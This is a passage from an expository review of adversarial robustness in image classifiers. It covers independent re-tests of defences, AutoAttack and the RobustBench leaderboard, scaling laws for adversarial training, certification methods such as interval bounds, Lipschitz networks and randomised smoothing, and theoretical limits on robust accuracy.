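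On CIFAR-100, though, the combination was slightly worse under the same Auto-PGD attack, at 17.95% compared with 19.02%. Both versions also trained on FGSM examples with a budget of only 3/255, a weak form of adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards would improve on PGD training. The study included no attack designed for the combined defence, which the paper names as a limitation. Training by rewards took about 300 minutes, fifteen times as long as ordinary training.

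### Weak targets, and what survival is worth

Seven out of nine and thirteen out of thirteen are not reliable estimates of the failure rate of defences in general, because re-testers may choose defences they expect to break. Carlini and Wagner picked one prominent defence in 2016, and Popovic and colleagues needed only one counterexample. A researcher who fails to break a defence may also have nothing to publish.

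The objection has less force against the 2018 re-test, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose their targets by a rule. They took every accepted ICLR paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so all the targets had passed peer review. The rule included one easy target, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which its designers had said they did not intend as a defence. The re-test lowered the claims for seven of the nine defences, or six of eight without the detector. It failed to lower the claims for the other two, which shows that a re-test can come out in the defender's favour.

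How defences were selected for re-testing affects what one may infer about the rest, but not the verdict on any single broken defence. The re-tests mainly show that defenders' own evaluations predicted robustness poorly, even when the defenders used strong attacks or tried to adapt them. A new defence tested only by its designers deserves little confidence, and even less if it relies on rounding, randomness or a long computation before the classifier.

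How much an independent re-test should raise confidence in a defence depends on how often re-testers break bad defences. Suppose one in five promising defences is as robust as its designers say, and a competent re-tester breaks four in five of the others. A defence that survives one re-test has a 56% chance of being sound, and one that survives two has an 86% chance. The 86% figure assumes that the two re-testers would miss different things. If both run the same standard attacks, the second re-test adds very little.

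PGD training has held up best under re-testing. Several independent groups have attacked its CIFAR-10 network, and together they have lowered its robust accuracy only from 45.8% to about 44%.

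## Benchmarks and scaling studies

Adaptive re-tests are hard to compare because each defence is tested with a different attack. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a standard test that anyone can run on a classifier without tuning the attack. RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which gives a fairly consistent record of progress since 2018.

### How AutoAttack works

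AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two are forms of Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the ratio of score gaps described earlier and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, also targets nine wrong classes, but it looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a budget. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. Each run of a gradient attack takes 100 steps, so an image that survives all four attacks has been through 1,900 gradient steps as well as the queries.

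Each attack tries only the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues demonstrated the two forms of Auto-PGD on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 46 of which the network classified correctly before any attack. The first attack made the network misclassify 19 of the 46, which left 27 of the 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 54%. The second made it misclassify one more, which lowered robust accuracy to 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same pictures had left robust accuracy at 58%.

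Auto-PGD halves its step size when progress stalls, and Croce and Hein tied the timing of its checks to the total number of iterations. In a run of 100, it checks after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first stretch, with a step size of 2ε, lets the attack search widely, and the more frequent checks later on let it settle on a maximum. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous update, so the attack keeps some of its direction while the steps are still large. The number of iterations is the only setting left to choose, and AutoAttack fixes that too, so a defender can't make a model look robust by choosing a poor step size.

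All three gradient attacks can fail if a network masks its gradients. Square Attack may still find adversarial examples in that case because it uses only the network's scores. Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on a lack of variety in the attacks, since most researchers had relied on PGD or on weaker attacks such as FGSM. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of the set because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the models tested.

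Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Entry rules and adaptive attacks on RobustBench

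A fixed set of attacks can't be adapted to each defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which defences may enter the benchmark. A classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the rounding, randomness and long computations behind most of the failures in the 2018 re-test.

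Croce and colleagues give a practical reason for each rule. Attackers can get around zero gradients with BPDA, but they have to choose the approximation for each defence. Averaging over a random defence's outputs is not always enough, and if the defence's label for a picture varies from run to run, robust accuracy needs a different definition. Computing gradients through an optimisation loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather exclude a good defence than publish a badly overestimated score.

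The RobustBench maintainers test each submitted model themselves with AutoAttack, which raises a flag when its result may be unreliable. If it does, they run adaptive attacks of their own and invite others to do the same. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a column headed "best known", its lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far.

A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020 shows that the standard test exposes some weak defences but may overestimate the robustness of others. Four defences with clean accuracies of about 90% had robust accuracies below 2%, and two of the four came from papers at major conferences. But k-winners-take-all still scored 18.50%, although an adaptive attack by Tramèr and his colleagues had reduced its accuracy almost to zero (possibly on a different network).

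The difference between the two columns also affects which model holds the record. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an add-on, applied after training, that removes small variations from a network's internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a large network with this add-on as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10%. Their list appears to use the best known figures, since it gives 66.56% rather than 66.58% for the leading model of 2021. If so, an attack other than AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy by about two more points.

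For six networks with the add-on, that list also includes a network with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy but no add-on. In all six pairs, the version with the add-on has lower robust accuracy, by 0.26 to 2.13 points. The designers had tested a small network with their own adaptive attack, which was stronger than PGD, and the add-on still showed a clear advantage. The later figures suggest that the add-on obstructs AutoAttack without making networks more robust.

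### The record since 2018

The table shows the rise in the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first row comes from the 2020 copy of the leaderboard and the rest from the later list. AutoAttack dates from 2020, so the figures for 2018 and 2019 are later measurements of older models.

| Year | New element | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
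| 2019 | TRADES (tested at 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Unlabelled photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Changes to data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Pictures from a better generative model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Generated pictures and a revised architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Network and data sizes chosen with scaling laws | 93.68% | 73.71% |

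*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that the 2024 model was still in first place in June 2026. In July, Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting models, so the lack of newer entries doesn't prove that progress has stopped.

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in the list maintained by Croce and colleagues is 59.68% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, from a large transformer with a clean accuracy of 78.62%. A 50-layer residual network from 2019 reached 29.22%. The MeanSparse version of a similar transformer reaches 62.12% under AutoAttack but is listed at 58.92%.

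Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy for most of this period, but robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.92 points less accurate. For 30 ImageNet models, the average gap was 8.52 points. He took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources rather than retraining them, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in his comparison is 99.50% accurate, nearly six points above the 2024 record holder.

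### Extra data and larger networks

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added unlabeled photographs to the training set after labeling them with a classifier. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) added pictures generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. It used 50 million of these pictures to train its largest network. The leaderboard doesn't count generated pictures as extra data.

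Several groups trained the same two architectures on different data, which helps separate the effect of data from the effect of model size. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider it is than the basic design. The table gives robust accuracies from the leaderboard at 8/255.

| Training data | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
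| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | not listed | 57.14% |
| With unlabelled photographs (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| With generated pictures (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| With pictures from a better generator (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

Compared with CIFAR-10 alone, the larger network scored 8.7 points higher with unlabelled photographs and 13.6 points higher with the generated pictures of 2023. Using the larger network instead of the smaller one added only about three points in each row. The first two rows come from the same paper, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The later rows also reflect other changes in training.

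Model size helps much less without extra data. In the same 2020 paper, a WideResNet-34-20 trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 56.82%, and the WideResNet-70-16 improved on it by only 0.3 points. This fits the large gap between training and test results that Mądry and colleagues had seen in their wide network. The next section covers theoretical reasons to expect robust classification to need more examples than ordinary classification.

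### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked whether more data and computation would eventually solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. Researchers had already used such formulas to plan language model training.

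Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on generated images of seven levels of quality. The training sets contained between 5 million and 100 million images, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image only once. All the networks used the TRADES loss with ten-step PGD. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best.

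One of their formulas for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants to fit. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Lower picture quality raises both B and E, so no quantity of poor pictures can bring the loss down to the level that perfect ones allow. The fitted floor was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect data. These losses combine performance on clean and attacked pictures, as TRADES does.

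The formula predicted the losses well for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good data, the number of weights and the number of images should both grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so quadrupling the computation should roughly double both.

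By this standard, the record-holding network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, raised the record to 73.71%. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

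The scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect data. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to running 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024 for 3,000 years. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

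The prediction about compute is more persuasive than the exact ceiling. A formula with a constant term E implies a ceiling unless the fitted value of E is zero, and that value depends on the formula. A second version that treated data quality differently put the floor for perfect data at 0.52 instead of 0.48. Both versions also extrapolate far beyond any network yet trained. The experiments covered one dataset, one family of architectures and one training method, so a better algorithm could have a different ceiling. They do show that gaining robustness by scaling up this method takes a very large amount of compute.

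### How people label the attacked pictures

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer show the object named by their label. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three people and GPT-4 (a language model that accepts images) labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the clean versions.

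On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would also get right the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the attacked pictures correctly, which gives it 85.31% on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

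These results undermine the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, a network that answers "deer" agrees with people but is marked wrong. A network could score 100% on such pictures only by ignoring visible changes that would lead people to a different answer. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The network still failed on 1,902 pictures that passed the validity test, so invalid pictures explain only part of its shortfall.

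The estimate for people is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so at least 30% of their errors on the attacked pictures may reflect photographs that were already hard to label. The 90.46% figure also does not measure how well people withstand attacks, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network, not people. The estimate depends on which pictures fooled one particular network, so its close match with the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence.

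The problem may also be specific to robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial examples fooled people more easily when researchers had computed them on a robustly trained network. The problem doesn't cast much doubt on the 2013 results for ordinary networks.

### Changes outside the tested norm and budget

Robust accuracy can fall quickly as ε grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, PGD training gave an 18-layer network an accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255 if a larger change would go unnoticed.

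Changing the norm can also lower the score. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten leaderboard models. The figure is only a rough guide, because the paper's list of models contains errors. For example, it lists a WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 at 64.58%, but the leaderboard gives that score to a much larger network and 60.73% to the smaller one. Better evidence comes from the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness to ℓ∞ changes carried over only partly to ℓ2 changes.

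Robust networks handle some non-adversarial changes to an image worse than standard networks do. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. The most accurate of the three in fog had the lowest robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

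Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, though fog is an unfavourable case. The leading ℓ∞ model of 2021 scored 82.82% on their corruption benchmark, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network, but it was also larger and trained on more data. One therefore can't tell from an ℓ∞ score whether a model will do better or worse than an ordinary one on a particular kind of corruption.

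## What has been proved

There are two kinds of mathematical results about robustness. A certificate covers one trained network and one input, and it holds against any future attack that stays within the stated norm and ε. Other theorems establish limits on what any classifier could achieve on a certain distribution of data. These limits hold only if the data satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and real images may not.

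A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can be confidently wrong about an input and still have a certificate there. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated radius.

### Bound propagation

Since exact verification is too slow for large networks, most methods accept bounds that are wider than necessary. Interval bound propagation follows the lowest and highest value that each unit could take under any allowed change. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it computes

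centre of the output range = W × (centre of the input range) + b

radius of the output range = |W| × (radius of the input range)

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the range.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

gap = h₁ − h₂ − 0.6

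The gap is the correct class's score minus the other class's, so the network classifies an input correctly whenever the gap is positive. For the input (0.55, 0.45), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.3.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the sum and the difference of the inputs can each move by at most 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The gap is at least 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1, which certifies the input.

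With a budget of 0.1, h₁ is at least 0.8. The second ReLU receives a value between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The bound on the gap is now 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the method gives no certificate. Yet no adversarial example exists at this budget, because the lowest gap for any allowed input is 0.1. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.45, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.65. The method can certify this input only for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

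*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that with more than two classes, the method needs a lower bound on the gap to every wrong class. The slack in the bounds tends to build up from layer to layer, so an ordinary deep network rarely gets a useful certificate. Tighter methods track how the units depend on each other, but need more computation. Another option is to train the network on the worst loss that the bounds allow, which pushes it towards weights that keep the bounds tight.

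*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that all the recent leading methods of certified training are built on interval bound propagation. That seems too broad, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods based on Lipschitz constants the unquestioned state of the art for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

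A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. If the top score exceeds the second-highest by m, no change with an ℓ2 norm below m/(L√2) can alter the label. With L = 1 and m = 0.7, that bound is just under 0.5, and one pass through the network is enough to compute it.

Multiplying the layers' separate constants usually gives a very loose upper limit on L. For AlexNet, the product of Szegedy and colleagues' bounds is so large that even a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 0.00001. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1. A ReLU already does. For the linear layers, they often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

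These constraints long kept such networks small, typically 32 million weights or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion weights. They updated the orthogonal matrices directly instead of recomputing them from unconstrained weights at every training step. They replaced convolutions, which mix neighbouring parts of a picture, with an operation that shifts some of the features by one position. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if all it does is shift the picture and possibly flip its sign.

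### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had yet scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units. They certify a smoothed classifier built from the network, without analysing the network itself. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the original network (the base classifier) would most often give to copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

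Let pA be the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's output stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

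The proof uses the most fragile base classifier that assigns class A to 90% of the noisy copies. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance t towards that boundary lowers the share for A from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − t/σ). A change of length 0.3 therefore leaves at least 75% of the copies in class A, and A keeps its majority until t reaches 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because with this linear classifier, class A loses its majority just beyond that distance.

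The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and design. However, its guarantee is for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ change of ε on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of 55.4ε, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only about 3/255. Certifying the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the same label to 99.975% of the noisy copies, even though the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28.

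Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

guess: classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as A

count: classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get A

bound: compute a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and set pB to 1 minus that limit

decide: return A and the radius if the limit is above one half, and otherwise abstain

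If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the lower limit is about 89.7% and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get class A, the lower limit on pA is 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or about 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

Each certificate thus has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, unlike those from interval bounds or Lipschitz constants. Computing one also took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card. Prediction alone needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The classifier then abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by making the vote almost even, using changes slightly shorter than R.

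Randomized smoothing relies on noise, as did the random defences that failed badly in the 2018 re-test. But its guarantee applies to the majority vote over all possible noise, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging over the randomness.

### Certified accuracies

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise and passed the result to a standard classifier. They ran the diffusion model once, at the step whose noise level matches σ. Running the full sequence of steps produces better-looking pictures when generating from scratch, but here it lowered the classifier's accuracy. They argue that the extra steps can only destroy information about the original.

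The table gives certified accuracies under the ℓ2 norm, with clean accuracy in brackets. The CIFAR-10 results for the newer method are from the version that also fine-tunes the classifier.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% (75%) | 79.3% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% (75%) | 65.5% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32% (65%) | 48.7% (87.3%) |
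| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% (66%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Each entry gives the best result from three noise levels at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. The newer method also used models trained with extra data. Its advantage shrinks as the radius grows, and at a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, an earlier method in the same comparison had reached 23.4%.

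Few attack results use the same norm and ε as the guarantees in the table, but Lee and Chandrakasan tested an ordinary wide network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Five steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.12%, whereas the table lists a guaranteed accuracy of 65.5% at the same budget.

The comparison is much less favourable at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Certifying robustness at that budget requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers certify at most 35.5%. The top model on the leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. These are different networks, so the gap reflects differences in model design as well as the looseness of the proof.

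On ImageNet the choice of norm matters even more. A standard picture has 150,528 values, so if an attacker changes them all equally, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 only guarantees protection against changes of up to a third of one brightness step on the 255-step scale. The same radius also protects against larger changes to a small number of pixels.

Two 2025 papers built on the method that Carlini and colleagues had introduced. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses the need to use the same noise level σ for all inputs, since low noise cannot certify large radii and high noise reduces accuracy at small ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors. This training gave 92.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best competing method.

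Hu and colleagues report the best certified accuracies so far among Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a gain of up to 8% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They also found that accuracy was still rising with model size, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks had stopped improving as they grew. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats Lipschitz networks and smoothing as joint leaders for ℓ2 certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing scales better than verification and certifies more.

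### A data model in which accuracy costs robustness

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this is unavoidable for one artificial distribution. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
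- the other d features are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 0.054, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the opposite class. The attacker cannot reverse x₁, because that would take a change of 2. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker,

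clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The 19% follows from the 5% of clean examples in which x₁ is wrong and contradicts the weak features. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all clean examples can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the 95% of examples with a correct x₁ look like these cases, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all examples. If all its errors on clean examples occur where x₁ is wrong, it gets none of the remaining 5% right under attack.

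More training data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. The bound assumes that the weak features contain information about the label that x₁ lacks, and that the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse them all.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses a two-feature version of the model to object to the budget. It argues that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because they now more plausibly belong to the other class. The objection is stronger with many features. In the numerical case above, a typical altered input with a correct x₁ is about 3.5 million times as likely to come from the opposite class as from its own, so the theorem counts the classifier as wrong for giving the more probable label.

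Only experiments can show whether photographs behave like this model. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. These results fit the theorem, but imperfect training methods could also lower clean accuracy.

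### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the trade-off is not inherent in real pictures. For each of four datasets, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two pictures with different labels, both within the training set and between the test and training sets (see table). Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

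| Dataset | Test to training set | Within training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances between pictures of different classes exceed 2ε, so the regions an attacker can reach from two such pictures do not overlap.

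They then proved that if every possible picture of one class is at least 2r from every possible picture of another, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. This classifier picks the class whose nearest possible picture is closest to the input. A clean picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others, so after a change smaller than r it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. With a separation of 0.212, this would give perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 to changes of up to about 27/255.

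This theorem requires separation among all possible pictures, but Yang and colleagues measured it only in the datasets, as they acknowledge. Their measurement is also weaker evidence against the trade-off than it appears, because a sample can be well separated even when no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the distribution it came from. For example, if 60,000 examples were drawn from the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the attacker's budget.

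In the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, a small minority of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures looked to most raters like another class. This suggests that some classes are closer together than the datasets show.

Yang and colleagues found evidence that current training methods are partly responsible for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Under ten-step PGD, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES (with β = 6) from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised its accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. For plain adversarial training, however, dropout slightly lowered accuracy under attack. TRADES's accuracy on clean images stayed near 85%, compared with 93.81% for ordinary training, so better generalisation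 did not remove the trade-off.

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a training set may not contain enough information to find it. The distance-based classifier in the proof requires every possible picture of every class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also distinguishes between whether a robust classifier exists and whether it can be learned, using a family of artificial distributions. For each distribution, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. According to the paper, this does not imply that a robust classifier can be learned.

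### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many training examples robustness can require. In their Gaussian model, the two classes have averages θ and −θ, and each example is its class's average plus independent normal noise in each of its d values. The vector θ has an ℓ2 length of √d, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

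One training example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack, learning a robust classifier takes a number of examples between constant multiples of

ε²√d / log d and ε²√d

For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each picture.

A numerical example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights gives a new picture an average score of about 3,072 in favour of the right class. The score has a standard deviation of about 1,200, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

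The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a single training example, most of each weight is noise, and the sum is about 11,300. At ε = 0.27, the attack lowers the score by about 3,050, which reduces accuracy to roughly one half. Averaging 100 training examples cuts the noise in each weight to 0.45 and the sum to about 3,080. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 830, and the classifier withstands it. Noisy weights barely reduce clean accuracy because their errors cancel, but an attacker can make all the errors add up.

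The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. With few examples, any estimate of θ that the data support has small entries, so the attacker can subtract it from pictures of one class and add it to pictures of the other. The training data then no longer help to tell the classes apart. The same change to every picture in a class works against any classifier the defender has trained, so adversarial examples in this model also transfer between classifiers.

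The proof requires a random average picture and independent Gaussian noise in every value. Real photographs do not meet these conditions, since neighbouring pixels vary together and pictures of one class differ in far more structured ways. Schmidt and colleagues argue that any richer problem that contains their model must be at least as hard, but they did not prove that classifying photographs is such a problem. The formula also has unspecified constants, so no one can use it to predict how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need.

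Their second model shows how much the distribution matters. Every pixel is either 1 or −1, and noise flips some of them at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and can learn robustly from a single example. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so the dataset comes close to fitting this model, which helps explain the thresholds in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

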